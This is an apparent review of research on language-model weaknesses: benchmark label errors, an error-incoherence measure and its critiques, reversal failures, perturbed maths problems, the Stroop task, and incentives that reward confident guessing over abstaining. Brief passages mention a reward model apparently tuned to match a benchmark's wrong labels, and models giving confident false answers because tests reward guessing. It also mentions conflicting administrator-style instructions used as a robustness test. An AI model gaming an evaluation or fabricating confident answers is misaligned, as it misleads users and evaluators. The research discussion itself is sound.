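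Models do sometimes agree with wrong labels. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) used the answers of 114 models to find questions with suspicious patterns of right and wrong answers. Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95 percent had wrong labels. One leading reward model agreed with the wrong labels 78 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for similar models, which suggests that it was trained on the benchmark or tuned too closely to it. Land also notes that new benchmarks often reuse old questions, along with their mistakes.

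When the best models are within a point of each other, bad labels can decide which comes first. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) argues that this happens in tests of whether a model can pick the right meaning of an ambiguous word. After experts changed 211 labels, 190 of GPT-5.5's answers to those items went from being marked wrong to being marked right, and 5 went the other way. GPT-5.5 could not have memorised the new labels, because they did not exist when OpenAI trained it.

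*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports that bad labels or bad questions caused the majority of recorded errors on most of the supposedly saturated benchmarks it examined. But after the benchmarks were cleaned and every remaining failure was checked by hand, almost every model still made genuine mistakes on almost every benchmark.

### Random slips or consistent mistakes?

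Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how far a model's errors repeat. Their motive was a question about AI safety: whether a capable system that fails will consistently pursue the wrong goal or behave erratically. They split error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. The main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if every mistake repeats exactly and 1 if the mistakes cancel out on average.

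The calculation is simplest for code. Suppose a model's program passes a certain test with probability $p$ each time the model attempts the task, and a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Then

$$\underbrace{1-p}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{(1-p)^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{variance}}$$

and dividing the variance by the error leaves $p$. Over many equally weighted tests, error-incoherence is the chance that a new attempt would pass a test that the model has just failed. Model A would score 97 percent and Model B zero.

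For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a version based on probabilities:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\text{CE}(y,f)\right]}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{D_{\text{KL}}(y\,\|\,\bar f)}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\text{KL}}(\bar f\,\|\,f)\right]}_{\text{variance}}$$

Here $y$ is the distribution with all the probability on the correct option, $f$ is the set of probabilities from one attempt, and $\bar f$ is a geometric average of $f$ over all attempts. CE is the same kind of penalty as the training loss, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are.

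The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family with up to 32 billion parameters, all from 2025. They answered graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU) and questions about their own attitudes to topics such as being shut down, and they fixed bugs in real software (SWE-bench). The models attempted each question at least 30 times. On GPQA and MMLU, the researchers also changed the sample questions in the prompt, so the variance on those two tests includes sensitivity to the prompt as well as chance. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained tiny models to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function.

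| What changed | Where | Share of error due to variance |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning or more actions, across questions | All four kinds of task | Rose |
| Longer reasoning or more actions, on the same question | GPQA and SWE-bench | Higher in the longer half of attempts |
| Larger model, easy questions | MMLU, Qwen3 | Fell |
| Larger model, hardest questions | MMLU, Qwen3 | Level or rose, with much noise |
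| Larger model, imitating the algorithm | 47,000 to 5 million parameters | Rose |
| Larger reasoning budget | GPQA | Fell slightly, except for Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Averaging up to 32 answers | GPQA, o4-mini | Fell |

The larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On the hardest questions, however, bias shrank faster than variance, so inconsistency made up a larger share of the remaining error. Averaging $E$ answers cut the variance to about $1/E$ but did not change the bias, which is why voting would help Model A and not Model B. Voting works for exam questions but is much harder to use for an agent, because actions such as sending an email can't be repeated and averaged.

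The fall on easy questions agrees with GPT-6.2 Astra's results on Humanity's First Exam, where the few remaining errors are nearly all consistent. But wrong answer labels may explain part of the fall. Hägele and colleagues assume that every label is correct, so errors caused by a wrong label count as bias. As models improve on easy questions, mislabeled questions make up a larger share of the recorded errors, which would make the errors look more consistent even if the models' real mistakes were as random as before.

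### Objections to the measure

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, LessWrong user RobertM objects that "incoherence" suggests confused behaviour, whereas the measure is only a ratio. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent even though it hardly ever errs, while a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent.

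Sohl-Dickstein, the paper's senior author, accepts the point about the broken model and replies that the measure describes what errors look like, not how often they occur. The team revised its blog post to clarify this, and Sohl-Dickstein apologised for sloppy parts of the original. In another reply, under RobertM's post, the team suggests that "cross-sample error-consistency" would name what they studied more precisely. With that name, most of this objection goes away, and the measure is useful for deciding whether a retry is worthwhile.

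A second dispute is whether models become more incoherent as they get larger. According to the paper's abstract, they do "in several settings". RobertM calls this selective because, for Google's Gemma 3 models, error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose only slightly on the hardest. Sohl-Dickstein replies that two of three settings show a robust increase. But one of those is the experiment with tiny models, and the other is a survey in which some people ranked animals, people, organisations and AI systems by intelligence and others ranked them by coherence. Neither is strong evidence about large language models, for which the results are mixed. Hägele and colleagues now describe the relationship as "inconsistent" in their blog post.

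The finding about reasoning length is more robust, but its cause is unclear. Models reason longer on harder questions, and one commenter under RobertM's post thought it obvious that harder questions would produce more haphazard mistakes. Comparing attempts at the same question holds difficulty fixed, and in that comparison the longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were less consistent. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for this result. A long argument can make almost any of the options look plausible, while a short one may do so for only one or two. The inconsistency would then come from the question rather than from the model becoming less coherent as it reasons, and the experiments can't rule this out.

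Another commenter pointed out that acting unpredictably is sometimes the best strategy, as in rock-paper-scissors. This limits where the measure applies, but it barely weakens the results on exam questions and software tests, which have fixed standards of success.

The measure also can't show why answers vary. The post *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* separates agents that lose track of information they were given, agents that never look for information they need, and agents that have what they need but weigh it wrongly. It proposes repeating the failed tasks with the key information placed just before the decision. If the agent now succeeds, it had lost track of that information. If it still fails but succeeds when explicitly prompted to ask for more information, it had not looked for what it needed. The author expects losing track to explain most of the inconsistency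 in long tasks, but reports no experiment.

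## Which well-known weaknesses did better models fix, and which remain?

Newer language models do much better on most of the simple tasks that earlier models got wrong and that critics often cited as evidence of lasting limits, although they often need reasoning or a tool to do so. They have improved least at recognising impossible premises. The early and newer results below often come from different tests, so they show the direction of change better than its size.

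| Weakness | Widely known since | Early result | Newer result | What seems to have helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-digit arithmetic | 2020 | GPT-3: about 9% of five-digit additions right | Number size stops mattering when small models write code | Size, then tools |
| Counting letters | 2024 | Leading models found two r's in "strawberry" | GPT-6.2 Astra: 98% on related text tasks, with every repeat correct | Reasoning |
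| Counting objects in images | 2024 | Four leading models: under 60% on simple visual tasks | GPT-6.2 Astra: 90% on visual tasks, with every repeat correct | Newer models, hardly reasoning |
| Analogue clocks | 2025 | Best model: 13% | Best model: about 50% | Unclear, perhaps training data |
| The reversal curse | 2023 | GPT-4: 79% forwards, 33% backwards | GPT-5: 83% and 74%, or about 95% and 93% with reasoning | Training data and reasoning |
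| Mathematics with changed numbers | 2024 | All 25 models scored lower | Clear change in 8 of 20 older models on re-analysis | Partly better statistics, and code |
| Mathematics with irrelevant details | 2023 | One clause cut accuracy by up to 65% | o4-mini: 97%, against 98% without them | Stronger models |
| Impossible premises | 2023 | GPT-4o mini flagged 7–8% | o4-mini did no better | Nothing tested so far |
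| The Stroop task | 2025 | GPT-4o: 15% on lists of 40 words | GPT-5: slightly better, or perfect with code | Tools, and size in a text version |

### Arithmetic, letters, objects and clocks

In OpenAI's 2020 tests, the largest GPT-3 model added two-digit numbers perfectly but failed at nine in ten five-digit sums. Smaller versions struggled even with two digits, so increasing the model's size fixed part of the weakness. Tools can fix most of what remains. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) gave school mathematics problems to eight small open models. When the models worked in ordinary sentences, larger numbers predicted more mistakes in four to six of them, depending on the prompt. When the models wrote a short Python program for a computer to run, this effect was no longer significant. But running a program doesn't help if the model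 sets up the wrong calculation, and other researchers have found that large numbers can also cause mistakes in the setup.

Counting letters is hard for a different reason. A model receives "strawberry" as one or a few tokens, not as ten separate letters. With room to reason, it can write out the letters one at a time and count them. The 98 percent in the table is for the mathematics and rule-following questions in Humanity's First Exam, where extra reasoning helped a great deal.

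Extra reasoning hardly helped models count objects in that exam's pictures. Yet the newest models are far better at visual questions than those of 2024, so most of that gain must have come from their training or size.

Models have improved more slowly at reading analogue clocks. On ClockBench, a 2025 test, people read 89 percent of the clocks correctly, while the best of 11 models read 13 percent. Stanford's 2026 AI Index reported that the best model got about half right. Part of the problem may be the training photographs, since advertisements usually show watches set to about ten past ten.

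### The reversal curse

A model that has learned "Alice's husband is Bob" may be unable to say who Bob's wife is. Berglund and colleagues named this the reversal curse in 2023. In their best-known test, GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but when given the parent's name, it named the celebrity only 33 percent of the time.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The researchers first checked whether each model could supply a fact when shown the passage leading up to it. For the facts GPT-5 could supply this way, it correctly answered 82.9 percent of questions that followed the passage's order and 74 percent of reversed ones. Reasoning added 12 points on the same-order questions and 19 on the reversed ones, which cut the gap from 9 points to 2.

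None of the 13 models did clearly worse on reversed questions in multiple-choice form. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the connection in both directions and only have trouble recalling it. The evidence doesn't establish this, because a model can answer a reversed multiple-choice question using only the forward fact. If the question is which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, the model can check each option by recalling where that band first played. Many Wikipedia facts also appear online in both orders, so a model may have learned the reverse separately.

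Experiments with controlled training data avoid this second problem, and they still easily produce the curse. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on facts in only one direction. It scored near zero on the reverse, and differently constructed fine-tuning data raised this to 50 percent. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports nearly equal accuracy in both directions when the training data contains both orders. It also finds that the models had learned what an inverse relation is, so word order was the main cause of the failure.

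*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) describes models trained to fill in hidden parts of a fact, which can remove the reversal curse. In one version, the model could reverse a fact only if the researchers sometimes hid the item that came first, so that the model had to practise predicting that item. Otherwise, accuracy was 0 percent. Even in models that passed, the internal representations of "A > B" and "B < A" were far apart, so these models had probably learned each as a separate fact rather than the general rule that one implies the other.

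### Changed numbers and irrelevant details

GSM8K is a collection of school mathematics problems that developers have used since 2021. In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested whether models had memorised it. They made 50 variants of each of 100 problems by changing the names and numbers, and called the result GSM-Symbolic. All 25 models they tested scored lower on the variants, and they concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning. In a harder version, they added a clause that sounded relevant but wasn't, such as a remark that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average. This cut accuracy by up to 65 percent.

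Długosz and colleagues re-ran the first experiment on 20 of the open models. Fifty variants of one problem are not 50 independent pieces of evidence, because a model that finds the original hard will probably find all the variants hard too. They therefore gave each problem its own difficulty:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{correct})}{1-P(\text{correct})}=\beta_0+\beta_1 V+u_q$$

$V$ is 1 for a variant and 0 for an original, $u_q$ is the difficulty of problem $q$, and $\beta_1$ is the effect of changing the names and numbers. They estimated $\beta_1$ 2,000 times for each model, each time with a new random sample of problems. The effect was statistically significant in 8 of the 20 models.

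The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, a difference Mirzadeh and colleagues had said was not significant. Długosz and colleagues measured the size of the numbers in each problem by adding up the base-10 logarithms of its whole numbers, so 12 and 300 give about 1.1 + 2.5 = 3.6. Once they accounted for this difference, the effect was no longer significant in four of the eight models.

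The causes also seemed to differ between models. Gemma-2b did better when its answer had to begin with a list of the known quantities, which suggests it had been failing to track them. Phi-2's problem disappeared when it wrote code, so it was probably bad at the arithmetic. For Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, memorised patterns remained the best explanation.

The re-analysis weakens the original claim without refuting it. With only 100 problems, a real drop can easily fail to reach statistical significance. Scores dropped for all 25 models, but this is weaker evidence than 25 independent results would be. All were tested on the same 100 original problems, so anything that made those unusually easy would have affected every model. The re-analysis also covers only models with fewer than 30 billion parameters and leaves out the irrelevant clauses.

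In August 2026, Golsefid returned to the same 100 problems in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* and altered them in seven ways, at up to five levels of severity. The scores below give more weight to larger alterations.

| Alteration | o4-mini (%) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (%) | GPT-4o mini (%) | Phi-4-mini (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0 | 94.3 | 89.3 | 72.3 |
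| Rewording | 96.5 | 91.7 | 86.7 | 68.5 |
| Misspellings and other noise | 98.9 | 93.5 | 85.3 | 47.2 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6 | 94.7 | 68.3 | 72.9 |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1 | 74.0 | 69.2 | 56.1 |

Rewording and irrelevant sentences hardly affected the two strongest models. This result is only roughly comparable with the old 65 percent figure, because the irrelevant sentences may have been easier to ignore than the clauses in GSM-Symbolic, and these problems have been public for years. But the same sentences lowered GPT-4o mini's score by 21 points, so they could still mislead a reasonably capable model.

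All four models did worse when given conflicting instructions. The mildest instructions suggested considering another method, and the strongest imitated commands from an administrator. Ignoring such instructions may not always be right, since a user who adds "disregard the above" may mean it.

### Impossible premises

Golsefid's seventh alteration made the problem unanswerable, so the correct response was to say so. Models did this reliably when the problem left out something essential (92 to 95 percent) and fairly reliably when it cited made-up evidence (78 to 90 percent). They were much less reliable when it involved values nobody could know yet (36 to 74 percent) or invented entities (33 to 67 percent).

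Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and o4-mini recognised impossible premises only 7 to 8 percent of the time. Such a premise might be that a worker earns an hourly wage for 30 hours in one day. The models usually did the multiplication and gave a number.

The test's design may explain some of this. The prompt asked for a final number in a fixed format, and people who set school mathematics problems often don't care whether the story is realistic. The same prompt did not stop models from pointing out missing information, but those problems had no number to calculate. The answers were judged by GPT-4o mini, and nobody compared its judgments with human ones.

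The small Phi-4-mini did best, at 47 percent. We can't tell from four models by three developers whether being smaller helped, but greater ability clearly didn't solve the problem among them. None was a leading model by late 2026, so the current rate could be very different.

### The Stroop task

In the Stroop task, a person sees a word such as "red" printed in blue and has to name the ink colour. Reading is so automatic that people slow down or occasionally say the word instead. In *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, Patel, Wang and Fan (2025) gave language models the task using pictures of word lists.

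TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test* reports that, when colour words were printed in mismatched colours, GPT-4o named 91 percent of the colours correctly with 5 words, 57 percent with 10 and 15 percent with 40. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 76 percent with 20 words and 24 percent with 40. People stay at around 95 percent even in long tests. Dolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*, reports even lower scores for the longest lists, probably because those lists mixed matching and mismatched words.

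The models were almost perfect when the lists contained strings of X's instead of words. This shows that they could identify the colours and track their position in the list, and that the words interfered.

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues ran a smaller test on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and found only slight improvement. GPT-5 could do the task perfectly if it wrote and ran code. Patel told Dolan that this avoids the task, much as a person could by blurring their vision. That objection is reasonable if the aim is to measure attention, but the code is good enough for someone who only wants a list of colours.

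Patel and colleagues think the cause is the transformer design, which has no mechanism that makes a goal override a strong habit. If so, scale shouldn't help much. The evidence on this is mixed:

- *CogBattery* (2026) used a text version of the task. Models fell from 92.6 percent on matching items to 55.5 percent on mismatched ones, while people fell from 97.6 to 92.5 percent. The models therefore lost 32 points more than people did. Among models with at least 27 billion parameters, the extra loss was only about 9 points. None of these larger models responded when it should have held back on another test of self-control, where people did so 21 percent of the time.
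- *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) used pictures of single words and found that size and instruction tuning reduced the interference but did not remove it. Its question, "What color is the word in this image?", is ambiguous, and a longer instruction changed the size of the effect.
- de Langis et al. (2026), in *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, found that models usually beat people on working memory but may be worse at suppressing automatic responses. Reasoning models often did not fully make up for this.

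The interference is real, but the results for larger models make it less likely that the models' design imposes a fixed limit. Patel also accepts that more training data would probably let models handle longer lists, though he expects that skill to be specific to the task.

### When larger models did worse

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest in 2022 and 2023 for tasks on which larger language models do worse. The organisers gave prizes to 11 tasks and proposed four causes for the worse performance.

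| Proposed cause | Example |
|---|---|
| The model repeats memorised text instead of following the prompt | The user asks for a famous saying with a different last word, and the model gives the usual ending |
| The model imitates mistakes in its training data | The model makes a common error in formal logic |
| The task contains an easier task that distracts the model | The model answers a question as if the word "not" were missing |
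| The sample answers in the prompt are correct but misleading | In every sample a good bet happens to win, so the model judges a new bet by its result instead of its odds |

Google researchers then tested larger models, including PaLM with 540 billion parameters. Performance still fell steadily with size on only four of the 11 tasks. On six others, it fell at first and then rose, a pattern the researchers called U-shaped scaling.

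The task with "not" shows how this can happen. Suppose a question has two options, a model would answer the version without "not" correctly with probability $a$, and it takes account of the "not" with probability $n$. If it misses the "not", knowing the fact leads it to the wrong option. Its accuracy is then

$$n\,a+(1-n)(1-a)$$

A small model that is at chance on the facts ($a=0.5$) scores 50 percent. A larger one that usually gets the facts right ($a=0.9$) but usually misses the "not" ($n=0.2$) scores 26 percent. A still larger one with $a=0.95$ and $n=0.9$ scores 86 percent. Both abilities improve throughout, but the score falls at first because the model learns the facts before it learns to handle negation. Someone who had tested only the two smaller models would have wrongly predicted that the largest would score even lower.

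Longer reasoning can have a similar effect. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema and colleagues designed tasks to expose this effect, and models did worse on them when they reasoned for longer. In one type of task, the model had to count two pieces of fruit, but the prompt also included irrelevant probabilities. Claude models became more distracted as they reasoned. OpenAI's o-series models resisted the distraction but tended to treat a question as a famous problem it resembled. On most tasks, more reasoning helps, as it did with reversed facts and rule-following.

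### Are the failures temporary, or do new ones replace them?

Researchers call a mixture of impressive abilities and basic mistakes "jagged intelligence." Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, reproduced it with the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles into order on a grid. Bhatia trained a small GPT on a million solutions to randomly scrambled boards, and it then solved 2,998 of 3,000 new boards.

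The model failed when Bhatia gave it a board one move from the solution. It also failed on an already solved board, where it only had to stop. It assigned its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97 percent.

Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a set of a million boards would most likely contain none. The easiest boards were therefore rare in the model's training. A general-purpose model trains on far more varied material and should have fewer gaps like this, but the example shows that a task can be easy for people and still be missing from a model's training.

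One way to read the history of these weaknesses is that they are temporary. Most of the failures in the table have become much rarer, and people who took a particular failure as proof of a permanent limit have often been shown to be wrong within months. Newer models have also improved on questions that weren't chosen with them in mind. GPT-6.2 Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on Humanity's First Exam, whose prompts had to fool panels of models that included neither of them.

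The other reading is that each fix corrects only the failure it targets. Developers can train a model to count letters or reverse facts once these failures are well known, but it will then make equally puzzling mistakes elsewhere. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* reports separately stored facts, which fits this view.

Models also often fail the "carwash test", a newer question that asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash a short distance away. They recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. In *The Carwash Test, Part II*, chorrocks counted 21 clear failures and 11 clear passes in 51 runs. With reasoning off, GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all gave the same wrong answer, word for word. Four different models would be unlikely to produce identical text, so the service may have used one model or a stored answer for all of them.

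With reasoning on, models of this generation do well on such questions. In *Historical run · GPT vs Opus · May 2026*, calvinnwq (2026) gave 94 modified riddles, wording traps and common-sense questions to two OpenAI models (GPT-5.4 and 5.5) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8). Every run got 92 or 93 right, and each question was answered correctly in at least one run. This is one person's benchmark, and it doesn't show how the models would do on traps that nobody has thought of yet.

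The claim that fixes are local is hard to test, because its supporters can cite any new failure as evidence. Millions of people now look for funny mistakes, and they would keep finding some even if the total were shrinking quickly. A better test would be to give people a fixed number of hours to find simple questions that each new model gets wrong, and compare the number found for each model. If that number stayed level, fixes would be local.

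The two readings can both be partly right. A developer may fix one failure with examples that teach nothing more general, while larger models and longer reasoning make many other failures rarer. The evidence so far fits this combination best. The controlled experiments on reversal show that some fixes are narrow, and the gains on unfamiliar easy questions are too broad for narrow fixes to explain all of them.

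### Do better models fail just as badly?

In 2021, nost predicted that larger models would write sensibly for longer stretches but would "fall just as hard" when they failed. nost expected GPT-4 to contradict itself as badly as GPT-3 had in its Harry Potter plot, but a little less often.

nost described this as pointwise but not uniform convergence. Let $b_N(x)$ be how bad the answer to prompt $x$ is for a model of size $N$. The prediction is roughly that

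$$b_N(x)\to 0 \ \text{ for each } x, \qquad\text{but}\qquad \max_x b_N(x)\not\to 0$$

Any particular prompt stops getting bad answers once the model is large enough, but a model of any size still answers some prompt terribly. Fourier series, which approximate a curve by adding up waves, behave similarly. If the curve has a sudden jump, adding more waves improves the approximation at every fixed point nearby, but it always overshoots by about 9 percent of the jump somewhere very close to it.

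The part about frequency has held up well, and if anything nost was too cautious. In the same post, nost expected larger models to remain weak at abstract reasoning and thought little would come of it. That was clearly wrong, since models now help prove major theorems.

The severity of failures is harder to judge. The worst answers can still be absurd: advice to walk to the car wash defeats the purpose of the trip, and calculating a wage for a 30-hour day is an error a child might notice. But nost found the Harry Potter sample by searching through many ordinary ones, and a reader who searches long enough will find a terrible answer from almost any model. Comparing the worst examples will therefore tend to support the prediction even if most failures have become milder.

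nost made a stronger claim about failures in general: that models would make fewer mistakes, but not for increasingly understandable reasons. There is some evidence against this. Many of the counting errors in Humanity's First Exam were near misses, the sort of slip that people make. But small models may also have made many near misses, and nobody ran GPT-3 on the same pictures.

To settle the question, researchers could give the same prompts to several generations of models and ask people to rate how bad each wrong answer is, without telling them which model wrote it. If the number of wrong answers fell but their average rating stayed the same, nost would be right about typical failures and not just the worst ones.

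## Why do confident factual errors outlast gains in knowledge?

Language models know far more facts than they did a few years ago, but many still answer confidently when they don't know. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for a false statement that a model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because the real date is in autumn.

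A larger model will probably know more birthdays, but how it responds when it doesn't know one depends much more on how its developer trained it after pretraining than on its size.

### Facts that follow no pattern

A model that has learned English grammar can apply it to sentences it has never seen, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday from other people's. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) bases a theory of hallucination on this difference. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) likewise distinguishes systematic facts, which follow from underlying rules, from arbitrary facts, which a model can learn only by observing them.

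Limited capacity can keep a small model from learning rare patterns, but even a very large model can't learn a birthday that isn't in its training text.

The facts missing from a training set can't be counted directly, but a method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates how common they are from the facts that appear exactly once. Suppose a training set contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 percent of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. Removing one statement at random then has a 20 percent chance of removing that birthday from the set entirely. By the same reasoning, about 20 percent of new statements from the same sources should concern people whose birthdays are not in the set.

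A pretrained model imitates its training text, so if the text usually gives a date, the model will too. For a person it has no information about, 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the version of their argument that appeared in *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues prove that with at least 99 percent probability

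$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; s-\frac{2}{W}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

Here $s$ is the share of training examples that answer a question no other example answers, $W$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, $N$ is the number of examples, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration. In the birthday example, with $\delta=0$, the bound is about 18 percent.

The number of facts that appear once in the training text indicates how many other facts are missing from it. The model could memorise all the facts that appear once, so they need not be the ones it gets wrong. The argument also explains why models rarely get a country's capital wrong. Capitals appear many times in the training text, so $s$ is close to zero for them.

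*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) found in controlled simulations that hallucination rose roughly linearly with the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data, starting from about zero.

Invented book and article references are harder to explain this way. Authors and publishers mention the same work in many places, so references should rarely appear only once, yet models have often made up references. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may be the reason, given how many references a model encounters. More scale could reduce such errors.

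The theorem allows a model to avoid these errors if its $\delta$ is large. After ordinary pretraining, $\delta$ is small, since otherwise the model could lower its loss just by rescaling its probabilities. A model that replies "I don't know" to everything makes no false statements, but its $\delta$ is large because it poorly imitates text that usually gives answers. Post-training can make a model say "I don't know" more often without making it useless. The theorem therefore explains why pretrained models hallucinate, but it doesn't show that a finished assistant must.

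### Why guessing pays on most tests

Kalai and colleagues argue that models still hallucinate after post-training largely because of how developers measure progress. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and zero for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 10 percent chance of guessing correctly, a guess earns 0.1 points on average and abstaining earns nothing. Over 100 such questions, guessing earns about 10 points and produces about 90 false statements.

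A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and an error costs $t/(1-t)$, a guess with probability $p$ of being right is worth

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. A penalty of 1 makes guessing worthwhile above 50 percent confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75 percent, and a penalty of 9 above 90 percent. With a penalty of 1, the 10 percent guess is worth −0.8 points.

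Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They asked the questions once in the usual way and once with an instruction that abstaining would earn no points.

| Model and prompt | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | No answer (%) | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, usual prompt | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini, usual prompt | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 | −4.8 |
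| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 | −59.1 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 | −54.9 |

With the usual prompt, o4-mini answers more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini but makes almost four times as many errors. The instruction to guess reverses their order on accuracy. It raised GPT-5-mini's share of correct answers by 5.8 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 55.9. Only about one in ten of the extra attempts succeeded, so most of the model's original abstentions were sensible.

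Kalai and colleagues also examined ten influential tests, including IFEval and Humanity's Last Exam. Only WildBench gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and a judge following its scoring guide could still rate "I don't know" below a helpful answer with factual errors.

This is good evidence that common tests favour guessing, but weaker evidence that the tests are why models guess, because the researchers did not train two otherwise identical models under different scoring rules. GPT-5-mini's abstentions show that a developer can accept a lower accuracy score in exchange for fewer errors. The right penalty for errors in everyday use is also hard to choose, since people rarely tell a chatbot how serious a mistake would be.

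### Older models avoided more questions

Until about 2023, post-training generally made models less likely to avoid answering a question. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023. The tasks were addition, anagrams, geography, science questions, and practical jobs such as changing a conference timetable. The study used 15 phrasings for each type of task and classed every response as correct, wrong or avoidant.

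The later, post-trained models gave more correct answers but also more wrong ones, because they avoided few questions. GPT-4 avoided almost none. The models also did not reliably avoid the questions that people found hardest.

Zhou and colleagues found no level of difficulty at which models could be trusted across the tasks. GPT-4 was almost perfect on easy science questions, but the GPT models still failed some of the simplest anagrams. No LLaMA model got 60 percent of the easiest questions right on any task, after correcting for lucky guesses in science. Human checkers often accepted wrong answers, so they didn't make up for the models' errors. Only easy additions and a wider range of anagrams had low rates of both model errors and checking errors.

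Avoidance fell partly because models got better at following instructions. Zhou and colleagues also counted GPT-3's many replies that didn't answer the question as avoidance. Users could notice these replies more easily than a plausible wrong answer, even though the replies weren't a sign of caution.

The study did not cover models that reason at length or use tools. Extended reasoning and tool use have since removed many errors on simple tasks. Models have also begun declining to answer again, in a more useful way, as GPT-5-mini's results show.

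### Do the models that know most admit ignorance most?

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test that measures factual recall and abstention separately. The current version has 3,000 questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and models must answer without tools. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The hallucination rate covers only the questions a model didn't get right:

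$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong}+\text{partly right}+\text{not attempted}}$$

A model can have a high hallucination rate while making few errors overall. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives Claude Fable 5.2 the highest accuracy, 79 percent, and the highest net score, 67. The net score subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones, so the model answered about 12 percent of all questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate was about 57 percent because the rate counts wrong answers as a share of only the 21 percent of questions it did not answer correctly.

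Several figures below are calculated in the same way from published accuracy, net scores and hallucination rates. The results for Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.5 come from *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*.

| Model | Test version | Correct (%) | Hallucination rate (%) | Wrong, out of all questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Original | 43 | 58 | 33 |
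| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Original | 54 | 88 | 40 |
| GPT-5.5 | Original | 57 | 86 | 37 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Original | 67 | 73 | 24 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 79 | 57 | 12 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | About 65 or less | 4 | 4 or less |

Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium reasoning setting, has the lowest hallucination rate, but it is not the most accurate model. Its accuracy can't be much above 65 percent, because otherwise its net score would have put it among the top three.

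Wrong answers have become much rarer among the most accurate models, mostly because of gains in knowledge. If Fable 5.2 had kept Fable 5.1's hallucination rate, its greater knowledge alone would have cut wrong answers from 24 to about 15 percent. The comparison is rough because the two models were tested on different versions of the test. Artificial Analysis had removed questions that were too easy from the later version, so the gain in knowledge is probably larger than it looks.

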